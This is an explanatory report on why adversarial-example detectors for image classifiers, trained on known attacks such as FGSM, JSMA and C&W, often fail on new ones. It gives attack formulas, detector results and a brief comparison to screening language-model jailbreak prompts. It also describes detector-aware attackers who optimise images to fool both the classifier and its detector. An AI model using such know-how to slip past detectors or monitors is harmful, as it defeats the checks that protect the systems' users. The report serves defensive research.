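# Why adversarial detectors tuned on known attacks may fail against new attack methods

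## Attacks, scores and thresholds

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that has been altered, usually slightly, to make the model give a wrong output. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, add that the input should still resemble a valid one to a human. An adversarial detector is a second program that uses some measurement of the model's inputs to flag those that look altered. Its designer can test it on published attacks but not on future ones, so a detector that catches nearly every published example may still miss a new attack.

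Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classification. A classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network turns this list into one number per label, called a logit, and a final function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The network predicts the label with the highest probability. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes. An attacker tries to move an image across that boundary while keeping it close to the original.

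The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees the same panda in both.

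Detector experiments mostly use small images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel (3,072 numbers). CIFAR-10 is harder to classify. The networks used in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) correctly classified 99.4% of MNIST images and 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner also warn against judging a defence on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ somewhat from CIFAR-10's.

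### How the attacks alter an image

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from the same paper as the panda. Its formula is short:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and x′ the altered image. J is the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the model gets the label more wrong. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same amount ε, brighter where the sign is positive and darker where it is negative. It takes a single step and does not check whether the model's label has changed.

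Why such small shifts should be enough is less obvious. Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose there are n pixels and the weights have average size m. A shift of ε per pixel, always in the harmful direction, moves the sum by ε · m · n. So the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε however big the image is, while the effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels. Neural networks, they argue, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. (That confidence matters for detection. It suggests that many FGSM examples land well inside the wrong label's region, some way past the boundary.)

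The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) leaves most of the image alone and changes a few pixels a lot. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it for an attacker who has a particular wrong label in mind, the target. For each pixel i the attacker computes two rates. The first, a(i), is how fast the target's probability rises as the pixel brightens. The second, b(i), is the same rate added up over all the other labels. The saliency of the pixel is

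S(i) = a(i) · |b(i)| if a(i) > 0 and b(i) < 0, and otherwise S(i) = 0

so a pixel counts only if brightening it helps the target and hurts the rest. Few single pixels pass both conditions, and for that reason the attack works with pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel has rates of 5 and 0.1 and fails because its second rate is positive. Another has −0.5 and −6 and fails because its first rate is negative. Added together they give 4.5 and −5.9, and the pair passes. The attack raises both pixels of the best pair by a full +1, which takes them to white, then recomputes the rates and picks again. It stops when the model outputs the target or when the number of changed pixels reaches a cap. On MNIST it succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed on average 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32 of them.

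Neither method looks for the smallest change that would do the job. The attack in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, usually written C&W, does. It treats the altered image as the unknown in an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( Z(other) − Z(target), −κ )

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the two images. In the second, Z(target) is the logit of the label the attacker wants and Z(other) is the highest logit among the remaining labels, so f is positive as long as Z(target) is lower than Z(other). The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. A repeated search finds the lowest c that still works, and gradient descent minimizes the objective, taking thousands of small steps where FGSM takes one.

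The confidence setting κ (kappa) sets how large a lead the search tries to give the target's logit over its best rival's. Suppose the target's logit is 9 and the rival's is 7, so the rival's minus the target's is −2. With κ = 0, the loss term is the larger of −2 and 0, which is 0, and widening the lead can't lower it. The search then only shrinks the change to the image, until the image sits just past the boundary. With κ = 5, the loss term is the larger of −2 and −5, which is −2, and the search can keep lowering it until the target leads by 5. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner call the results low-confidence and high-confidence adversarial examples. The same named attack can therefore produce both images close to the boundary and images far beyond it.

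With κ = 0 and randomly chosen targets, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image they tried, at an average straight-line distance of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. They also ran FGSM on the same task, adjusting the step size for each image, and it reached the chosen target on only 42% of the MNIST images.

Two more attacks recur in the detector literature. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the model as if it were linear, steps to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. It also lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that needs only the labels the target model returns. The attacker trains a substitute model on those labels, attacks the substitute with a method such as FGSM or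 JSMA, and sends the results to the target. In one test, a commercially hosted model misclassified 84.24% of them. The attack works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. The other four attacks are white-box attacks, which require the model's weights.

The table compares the three main attacks on one imagined MNIST image of a 3. Researchers measure how much an attack changes an image in three ways. L0 is the number of pixels changed, L2 is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. FGSM keeps L∞ small, JSMA keeps L0 small, and the version of C&W given above keeps L2 small. Carlini and Wagner also built versions for L0 and L∞. The last column shows how far the wrong label's logit exceeds the next highest, which is a rough stand-in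 for distance past the boundary.

| Attack on the imagined 3 | Pixels changed (L0) | Largest change (L∞) | Total distance (L2) | Lead of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 784 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 6 |
| JSMA | 32 | 1.00 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| C&W, κ = 0 | 200 | 0.125 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| C&W, κ = 10 | 200 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 10 |

The FGSM and JSMA changes follow the settings described above, ignoring the fact that some pixels reach black or white and can't change further. The total for C&W at κ = 0 is close to the reported average. The leads and the other C&W figures are invented. On a different image of a 3, the same FGSM step might overshoot the boundary by more or fail to cross it, because FGSM doesn't adjust the step size to the image.

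A detector sees the altered image but not the original, so it has to rely on traces of the change. FGSM leaves a faint grain over the blank background, and JSMA leaves isolated white specks. C&W at κ = 0 leaves little that is visible, but its image is so close to the boundary that a small change could restore the original label. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) base a detector on this closeness to the boundary in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*. They hypothesize that most existing attacks, because they keep the change small, leave their examples near the boundary, where slight random changes to the model will often flip the label. A detector that looks for specks would do well against JSMA but probably badly against C&W. One that tests for closeness to the boundary has trouble with examples deep in the wrong region, which C&W itself produces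 when κ is raised.

### A score and a threshold

Whatever trace it relies on, a detector of this kind computes a number for each input, called the score, and flags the input if its score lies beyond a fixed value, called the threshold. In the detector of Wang and colleagues, the score is the share of slightly altered copies of the model that give the input a different label than the original model does.

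Ten inputs are enough to show how people grade such a detector. Suppose that high scores are suspicious, that five normal inputs (inputs nobody has altered to cause an error) score 2, 4, 5, 9 and 30, and that five attack inputs score 7, 22, 35, 41 and 60. Put the threshold at 20. One normal input, the 30, lies above it, so the false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags, is one in five, or 20%. Four attack inputs lie above it, so the detection rate, the share of attack inputs that it flags, is 80%. Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other:

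| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 32 | 0% | 60% |

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate that came with it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR-10 that were themselves neural networks. The detectors could reach a detection rate of 70%, but only by wrongly flagging 40% of normal images, which Carlini and Wagner reasonably counted as a failure.

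AUROC grades the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In the example there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. The attack input that scored 7 beats three of the normal inputs, the 22 beats four, and the other three beat all five each. That makes 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 0.88. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area and the share of winning pairs are the same number.)

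Suppose that the attack inputs scoring 35, 41 and 60 came from FGSM, that the two scoring 7 and 22 came from C&W, and that the designer had only the FGSM examples. On those examples the score has an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 32 catches all three with no false alarms. The same threshold misses both C&W inputs. The score is still of some use against C&W, since it ranks the attack input above the clean one in 7 of the 10 pairs, an AUROC of 0.70. A threshold of 20 would have caught one of the two C&W inputs with one false alarm, but nothing in the FGSM data gave the designer a reason to set it that low. The detector therefore has two separate problems. The score separates C&W inputs from clean ones less well than it separates FGSM inputs, and the FGSM examples led the designer to set the threshold too high. Changing the threshold can fix the second problem but can't do much about the first.

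The meaning of such figures depends partly on which inputs count as normal. Wang and colleagues call an input normal only if the model labels it correctly, so they count a misclassified test image as adversarial even if nobody has altered it. Flagging such an image is therefore a success under their definition but a false positive under the wider definition used above.

### What counts as a new attack

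People who report that a detector handles "new" attacks can mean quite different things by "new". In the mildest sense, a new attack is a known method at a new strength. An attack is known if the designer used examples of it to train, tune or select the detector. If those examples came from FGSM with ε = 0.25, then FGSM with ε = 0.1 is new in this sense. So is C&W at κ = 10 if the designer collected C&W examples at κ = 0. The method is the same, but the scores may differ, as the last two rows of the first table suggest.

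An unseen attack is a different method that had no part in the detector's design and whose inventor did not have the detector in mind. For example, C&W is an unseen attack for a detector tuned on FGSM and JSMA. The line between a new strength and a new method is not sharp. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, for instance, split FGSM's single step into many small ones with a cap on the total change. The result could count as either, but it behaves very differently from the original. In Carlini and Wagner's 2016 comparison, it reached the chosen target on all of the MNIST images, while the single step did so on 42%.

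In both of these situations, the attacker does not take the detector into account. In a detector-aware attack, the attacker knows the detector is there and tries to fool both it and the model. Carlini and Wagner (2017) classify attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, a limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, and a perfect-knowledge attacker also knows its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker can include the detector in the objective of an attack like C&W and search for an image that the model mislabels and the detector accepts. This is a much harder test for a detector, and good results on unseen attacks do not carry over to it.

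Most of the evidence below concerns attackers who use unseen methods but ignore the detector. This is the easier of the two serious cases, so a detector that fails here is unlikely to work against someone who is trying to evade it.

Language models pose the same problem in text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists prompting attacks on generative models beside the older evasion attacks on classifiers. A designer who wants to screen prompts also has a collection of past attacks, a score and a threshold to set. The task is harder because a jailbreak need not be a small change to an existing input, and the next one may share hardly any words with those in the collection.

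## Training a detector on known attacks, and where it fails

The most direct way to build a detector is to treat detection as one more classification task and train a second network to do it. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, describe a plain version of the procedure:

1. Train the image classifier as usual. Then run an attack such as FGSM on every training image, which gives one altered copy per image.
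2. Label the originals 0 and the altered copies 1, and shuffle them together.
3. Train a second network to predict the label. Test it on images from outside the training set and on copies of them made with the same attack.

The second network outputs p, its estimate of the probability that the image is altered. Training lowers a loss that equals −log p for an altered image and −log(1 − p) for a clean one. For an altered image, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. After training, p is the score, and the usual threshold is 0.5. Gong and colleagues' detector correctly classified about 99% or more of both clean and altered images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

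Two other groups published variants in the same year. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a hidden layer of the classifier, so that its input was the classifier's internal values instead of the pixels. They froze the classifier's weights and trained only the detector. On CIFAR-10 the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, instead gave the classifier itself an extra label, "adversarial", and retrained it on a mixture of two thirds clean and one third altered images. On MNIST the retrained network caught 99.9% of FGSM images after training on FGSM, and 84% of JSMA images after training on JSMA. It wrongly flagged about 0.5% of clean digits.

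### What the training rewards

The loss depends only on how well p separates the two sets of images, not on whether an altered image fools the classifier. Any feature that distinguishes the sets will therefore lower it.

A detector trained on MNIST images attacked by FGSM with ε = 0.25 could do almost perfectly by counting pixels with a value of exactly 0.25. The background pixels of a clean digit are 0, and FGSM brightens some of them to 0.25 but can't darken the others. The same detector would miss FGSM images with ε = 0.1, whose brightened background pixels are 0.1, and JSMA images, in which a few dozen pixels jump to 1. This detector is hypothetical, but nothing in the training procedure favours a better one.

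Carlini and Wagner found a real case of the same kind in 2017. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed a detector based on principal component analysis, which represents an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. Adversarial MNIST images had unusually large weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner found that this was because those patterns consist mostly of edge pixels, which are almost always 0 in a clean MNIST digit and slightly above 0 in an adversarial one. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel had picked their statistic by hand, but a network trained on MNIST could easily learn to rely on the same difference.

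### A weaker step or a different method

Gong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM images with ε = 0.03 and then changed only the step size. The detector caught 99.97% of new images at 0.03 and all of them at 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.01 it caught 0.3%. They saw this all-or-nothing pattern throughout their experiments: detection was either close to 100% or close to zero. (A smaller step also fools the classifier less often, so some of the missed images were probably harmless.)

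Metzen and colleagues found the same one-way pattern on CIFAR-10. Detectors trained on small steps did reasonably well on large ones, but those trained on large steps did badly on small ones. Training on the weakest step that still fools the classifier can fail too. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the weakest version of one attack never did better than chance. A detector trained on a version three times as strong classified the weak images with 78% accuracy. The weak attack therefore left detectable traces, and Metzen and colleagues attribute the first detector's failure to the difficulty of training it.

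Changing the attack method hurts detection at least as much as changing the step size. Gong and colleagues report that a detector trained on FGSM did badly on JSMA and vice versa, though they give no figures. Their detector did transfer between FGSM and a variant that steps towards a chosen label. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM caught 9.63% of JSMA images, while one trained on JSMA caught 96.6% of FGSM images at ε = 0.275 and 77% at ε = 0.1.

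The two papers' results agree on transfer from FGSM to JSMA but disagree on the reverse. Part of the reason may be that Grosse and colleagues ran their attacks on the retrained network, which included the extra "adversarial" label. JSMA picks pixels that lower the combined probability of all labels except its target, and those labels now include "adversarial." The attack was therefore working against the detector to some degree, so 9.63% probably understates how well the detector would do against an attacker who ignored it. FGSM only moves the input away from the correct digit, so the input can end up labeled "adversarial."

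Metzen and colleagues tested more pairs on their ten ImageNet classes. The table shows the detector's accuracy on an equal mix of clean and altered images, so 0.5 is chance. The iterative attack is Kurakin's many-step version of FGSM. Both the iterative attack and DeepFool have L∞ and L2 versions.

| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative, L∞ | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
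| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

These accuracies understate the failures. Every test in a row uses the same detector and the same clean images, so any drop along the row comes entirely from the altered images, which make up half of each test. In the first row, accuracy falls from 0.89 on FGSM to 0.61 on the L2 version of DeepFool. The detection rate must therefore have fallen by twice as much, 56 percentage points, to at most 44%.

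The table also shows that transfer depends on direction. Training on the L2 version of DeepFool and testing on FGSM gives 0.84, while the reverse gives 0.61. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. It makes sense that a detector forced to find faint traces would also notice coarse ones. But in their own results, detectors trained on either FGSM or the L2 iterative attack fail on the other. They also rank DeepFool as the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, yet detectors trained on it there did not transfer well to the other attacks.

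### The early detectors against C&W

None of these three papers tested its detector on C&W images. Carlini and Wagner ran that test in 2017, after rebuilding all three detectors and confirming that they detected nearly all FGSM and JSMA images. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the detector.

The detector of Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images on CIFAR-10. It caught only 81% of C&W images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. Carlini and Wagner describe this weaker result as the best they could get after trying various training settings, which suggests that they retrained the detector on C&W images. If so, the detector did badly even on an attack it was trained on, and the result may not show a failure to carry over to new attacks.

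Carlini and Wagner do say that they trained the other two detectors, Gong's and Grosse's, on C&W images. On MNIST, Gong's detector caught 98% of new C&W images and Grosse's caught 98.5%. Grosse's network still assigned the correct digit to half of the few it missed. Training on C&W images aimed at any wrong label also worked for images aimed at a particular one. On CIFAR-10, however, both detectors reached a 70% detection rate only with a 40% false positive rate.

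A detector by Xin Li and Fuxin Li, which looks for statistical oddities in the hidden layers, also did worse on C&W than on an older attack. Its first stage had caught 80% of the images from the older attack with no false positives. When trained and tested on C&W, that stage caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false positives, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40%.

Retraining a detector on examples of the new attack does not always fix the problem. It works if the attack leaves a trace the detector can pick up, as C&W does on MNIST, perhaps partly because of the blank edges of its images. On CIFAR-10, the average C&W image in these tests was only 0.17 from its original in straight-line distance.

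One detector, proposed by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, held up better in the same comparison. It switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output varies. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with under 1% false positives. It caught 75% of C&W images on MNIST and, to Carlini and Wagner's surprise, 95% on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks that look more normal than normal images

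A detector's score can rank attack images as more normal than normal images, which is worse than failing to separate the two. Long, Lin and Yang (2024) compared eight detectors on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, and two of them did this.

Each detector takes several measurements of an image. Long and colleagues combined them by logistic regression, which gives each measurement a weight, adds up the weighted measurements and turns the sum into a probability. They set the weights using FGSM images and then scored images from five other attacks, three of which are new to this report. PGD is Kurakin's attack with random starting points added. Square needs no access to the model's weights and finds its changes by random search over thousands of queries. AutoAttack combines several attacks. The table gives AUROC values, and its last column shows each detector's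 result on PGD when its weights are set using PGD images instead.

| Detector trained on FGSM | FGSM | PGD | C&W | DeepFool | Square | AutoAttack | PGD, after training on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Density and uncertainty | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Local dimension | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
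| Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| JTLA | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LiBRe | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| EPS | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Dynamically stable system | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Feature squeezing compares the model's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, such as ones with fewer colour levels. It detects all five unseen attacks better than it detects the FGSM images used to set its weights.

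The density-and-uncertainty detector combines two measures from Feinman and colleagues. It uses how much the output varies and also density, which is high when an image's hidden-layer values lie close to those of training images with the same label. The detector does at least as well on C&W, DeepFool and Square as on FGSM, but its score drops to 0.03 on PGD and 0.07 on AutoAttack.

An AUROC of 0.03 means that in 97 out of 100 pairs of one PGD image and one normal image, the normal image gets the more suspicious score. No threshold can fix this, because one low enough to flag half of the PGD images would also flag at least 94% of the normal ones. Yet the measurements contain enough information to separate PGD images from normal ones. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.97, and retraining on PGD gives 0.98. The detector fails because its weights make PGD images score as less suspicious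 than normal ones, which the designer could not have known from the FGSM examples.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that normal images have a density of about 5 and FGSM images about 2. Logistic regression trained on these images learns that lower density is more suspicious. If PGD images have a density of about 9, they are just as unusual as FGSM images but get the least suspicious scores. Something like this probably happened here. PGD keeps stepping after the label has changed, and it can push an image so far into the wrong label's region that the image resembles typical training images for that label. Carlini and Wagner had already found a hint of this in 2017, when the C&W image on CIFAR-10 had a higher density than its original 80% of the time.

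The local-dimension detector estimates how quickly the number of neighbouring images grows with distance from the input. Its score drops to as low as 0.68 on Square, compared with 0.91 when it is trained on Square. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an image's hidden-layer values to the nearest label's cluster, allowing for the cluster's shape. Its score falls to 0.30 on PGD. Reversing its output would raise this only to 0.70, while retraining raises it to more than 0.99, so the detector's weights are wrong in size as well as direction.

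The next three rows make sense only alongside the last column. JTLA (which combines statistics from several layers) and LiBRe (which estimates the network's uncertainty) are close to chance on PGD and do little better after training on it, so most of their failure comes from weak measurements rather than from the attack being unseen. EPS, which measures how an image responds to changes made by an image-generating model, scores 0.76 on PGD whether or not it was trained on PGD. The last row is Long and colleagues' own detector, which repeatedly erases and repaints parts of the image and records how far the image and the model's outputs drift. Its largest drop is on DeepFool, where it scores 0.75, compared with 0.95 after training on DeepFool.

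The set-up used by Long and colleagues makes the reversals more striking. They kept only attack images that had fooled the classifier, so harmless images don't explain the low figures. They also counted images with random noise as normal, which should have kept the detectors from relying on graininess alone. PGD is the closest relative of FGSM among the five attacks. Similarity of method predicted success badly here, although it did so fairly well in the table from Metzen and colleagues.

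### Better on the known attack, worse on the others

What a detector measures can be as tied to the known attack as its weights are. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) tested this briefly in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*. For each input, their detector finds the training images that most helped the network reach its prediction and checks whether they are the input's nearest neighbours in a hidden layer. Most of them are when the input is normal, but few are when it is adversarial.

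Cohen and colleagues fitted two versions of the detector on FGSM images, one using measurements from a single layer near the output and the other using measurements from all layers. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10. EAD is a variant of C&W that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

| Layers used | FGSM (known) | JSMA | DeepFool | C&W | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
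| One | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

A designer who had only FGSM examples would choose the version that scores 1.00 over the one that scores 0.88, but the chosen version is worse on all five other attacks. The extra layers do contain useful information about DeepFool, since the version with all layers reaches 0.99 on that attack when trained on it. But when logistic regression is trained only on FGSM examples, it puts its weight on whichever layers happen to expose FGSM.

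The local-dimension and Mahalanobis detectors followed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but the pattern doesn't always hold. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 kinds of object, adding layers to Cohen and colleagues' detector raised its AUROC on JSMA from 0.81 to 0.90 and on PGD from 0.82 to 0.86, but lowered it on DeepFool from 0.79 to 0.64. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a general tendency in the literature for existing detectors to do reasonably well on FGSM and JSMA and less well on DeepFool and EAD.

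The same detector can also perform very differently in two laboratories. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis detector trained on FGSM scored 0.91 on PGD with one layer and 0.84 with all layers. Long and colleagues got 0.30 for the same pair of attacks on the same dataset, but they used a different classifier and added noisy images to the normal set, and either difference could matter. It is therefore risky to use results from one experimental set-up to generalize about how well a detector trained on FGSM detects PGD.

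### Detectors that carry over well

Several detectors trained on one attack do work on others, and the best results are hard to dismiss. Feature squeezing, with its weights set on FGSM, averages 0.91 over the five unseen attacks in Long and colleagues' comparison. Retraining it on each attack in turn would gain at most four points on any of them. A version of their own detector that looks only at the model's outputs and ignores the pixels also averages 0.91. They then joined that version with feature squeezing and JTLA, again using only FGSM images for training, and the average rose to 0.95, with no attack below 0.94. JTLA alone had been at chance on PGD. (If they picked this combination after seeing the individual results, the five attacks did have some part in the design.)

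The likely explanation for these successes is that the measurement moves in the same direction under all five attacks, even though they include methods as different as a random search, a boundary-seeking method and an optimiser. Most adversarial images seem to lose their wrong label when simplified, whatever attack made them, which would make FGSM examples good enough to set the weights.

Comparing the outputs of two classifiers also seems to work against new attacks. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018) feeds the output probabilities of two separately trained networks to a detector and reports that the detector generalises to unseen attacks. The paper tests white-box attacks that aim for any wrong label, and leaves targeted and black-box attacks for later work.

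In *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022) tried a related design on CIFAR-10. They paired an ordinary classifier with one trained to resist attacks, and trained the detector on the logits of both, using C&W images. The detector was 96% accurate on PGD and 94% on JSMA, but only 55% on FGSM, where chance is 50%. Half of each test set consisted of the same clean images, so the accuracy on PGD implies a false-positive rate of at most about 8%. From that limit, the detection rate on FGSM was between 11% and 18%.

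Osakabe and colleagues point out that FGSM is a weak attack, and the ordinary classifier still labeled 56% of the FGSM images correctly. It does no harm if the detector misses those. But the classifier got the other 44% wrong, and at least roughly a quarter of all the FGSM images must have both fooled it and passed the detector. The detector was also being transferred from a strong attack to a weak one, which should have been the easy direction according to Metzen and colleagues' rule.

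The other detector in the same experiment, a Mahalanobis detector also trained on C&W, showed almost the opposite pattern. It was 97% accurate on FGSM and 70% on JSMA, both unseen in training, but only 60% on C&W. An unseen attack can therefore be much easier to detect than the known one, and a good average over unseen attacks may mean only that the tests included easy ones.

### Training on several attacks

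A natural response to the narrowness of training on one attack is to train on several. Gong and colleagues did this with FGSM and JSMA. A detector trained on either one had failed on the other, but a detector trained on a mixture was more than 99% accurate on both. They compare this to training one classifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN together, which a network can learn even though the two datasets have little in common. Accuracy on FGSM and JSMA doesn't show whether the detector would catch a third attack, because both were in its training data.

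Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) address that harder case in *AED-PADA*. They attribute poor generalisation to training on a single attack, and argue that adding attacks at random is wasteful because many are near-duplicates. The results of Metzen and colleagues fit this view. Their detector trained on FGSM had similar strengths and weaknesses to the one trained on the L∞ iterative attack, so adding the second attack to the first would probably help little. Adding the L2 iterative attack would help more, because both detectors often miss the images it produces.

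Peng and colleagues choose their training attacks by how the adversarial examples differ rather than by how the attacks work. They first train a network to recognise which attack made an image, so that images from each attack occupy a region in the space of the network's internal values. They then group attacks whose regions overlap and pick representatives from the groups that together cover as much of the space as possible. In their experiments, a detector trained on these representatives generalised better than earlier detectors, including at small perturbation sizes.

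This approach may fail against new attacks for two reasons. It tries to cover the space of published attacks, and a new method may fall outside that space. Its last training step also relies on domain adaptation, a technique that adjusts a model to a new kind of data. As the paper describes it, domain adaptation normally uses unlabelled examples of the new kind during training, and a designer preparing for a future attack has none.

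## Measuring how sensitive each attack's examples are

Several of the detectors above failed because training on one attack gave their measurements the wrong weights. A detector that uses a single measurement has no weights to set, only a threshold. One such measurement is sensitivity, the share of small random changes, or mutations, that change the model's label for an input. Normal inputs mostly keep their labels under mutation, while adversarial examples often do not. How often adversarial examples change labels varies so much between attacks that a threshold suited to one attack can miss examples from another.

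### Two ways to count label changes

One research group published two definitions in 2018. In May, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, mutated the input. If f(x) is the label that the model gives to input x, and M is a set of slightly altered copies of x, then

input sensitivity of x = (number of copies m in M with f(m) ≠ f(x)) / (number of copies in M)

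The alterations, such as a change in lighting or a rectangle that covers a small part of the image, should be realistic and leave the content recognisable. A step size controls their strength.

In December, Wang and colleagues left the input alone and mutated the model. If G is a set of mutated models, then

model sensitivity of x = (number of models g in G with g(x) ≠ f(x)) / (number of models in G)

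They call this the label change rate. They mainly mutate the network by picking neurons at random and multiplying their weights by −1. The mutation rate is the share of neurons picked. The MNIST network has 236 neurons, so a rate of 0.01 inverts three of them. They discard any mutated model whose test accuracy falls below 90% of the original's, because a badly damaged model would change the labels of normal inputs too.

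Suppose a model labels an adversarial image of a 3 as 8. If it labels six of ten altered copies as 8, three as 3 and one as 5, four of the ten labels have changed, so the input sensitivity is 40%. If nine of ten mutated models label the unaltered adversarial image as 8 and one labels it as 3, the model sensitivity is 10%. Neither calculation uses the correct label, so a detector can compute both sensitivities on unlabelled inputs.

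The two experiments were similar in size. For the May paper, the researchers drew 500 normal images from each dataset, tried to make 500 adversarial images with each attack, and mutated every image 1,000 times. Some attempts failed, and the black-box attack produced only 174 usable images on MNIST. For the December paper, they collected up to 1,000 images per group and ran each image through 500 mutated models. They had 743 C&W images on MNIST and 1,000 images from each of the other attacks.

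The table gives the average sensitivities in per cent. "Size" means the step size for input mutation and the mutation rate for model mutation.

| What mutates | Dataset | Size | Normal | FGSM | JSMA | C&W | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | MNIST | 1 | 0.13 | 4.86 | 6.85 | 10.41 | 5.98 |
| Input | MNIST | 5 | 3.00 | 14.82 | 15.91 | 20.60 | 13.20 |
| Input | MNIST | 10 | 6.31 | 19.34 | 21.55 | 27.07 | 17.05 |
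| Model | MNIST | 0.01 | 1.28 | 47.56 | 50.80 | 12.07 | 44.94 |
| Model | MNIST | 0.05 | 3.88 | 54.54 | 59.07 | 27.73 | 53.97 |
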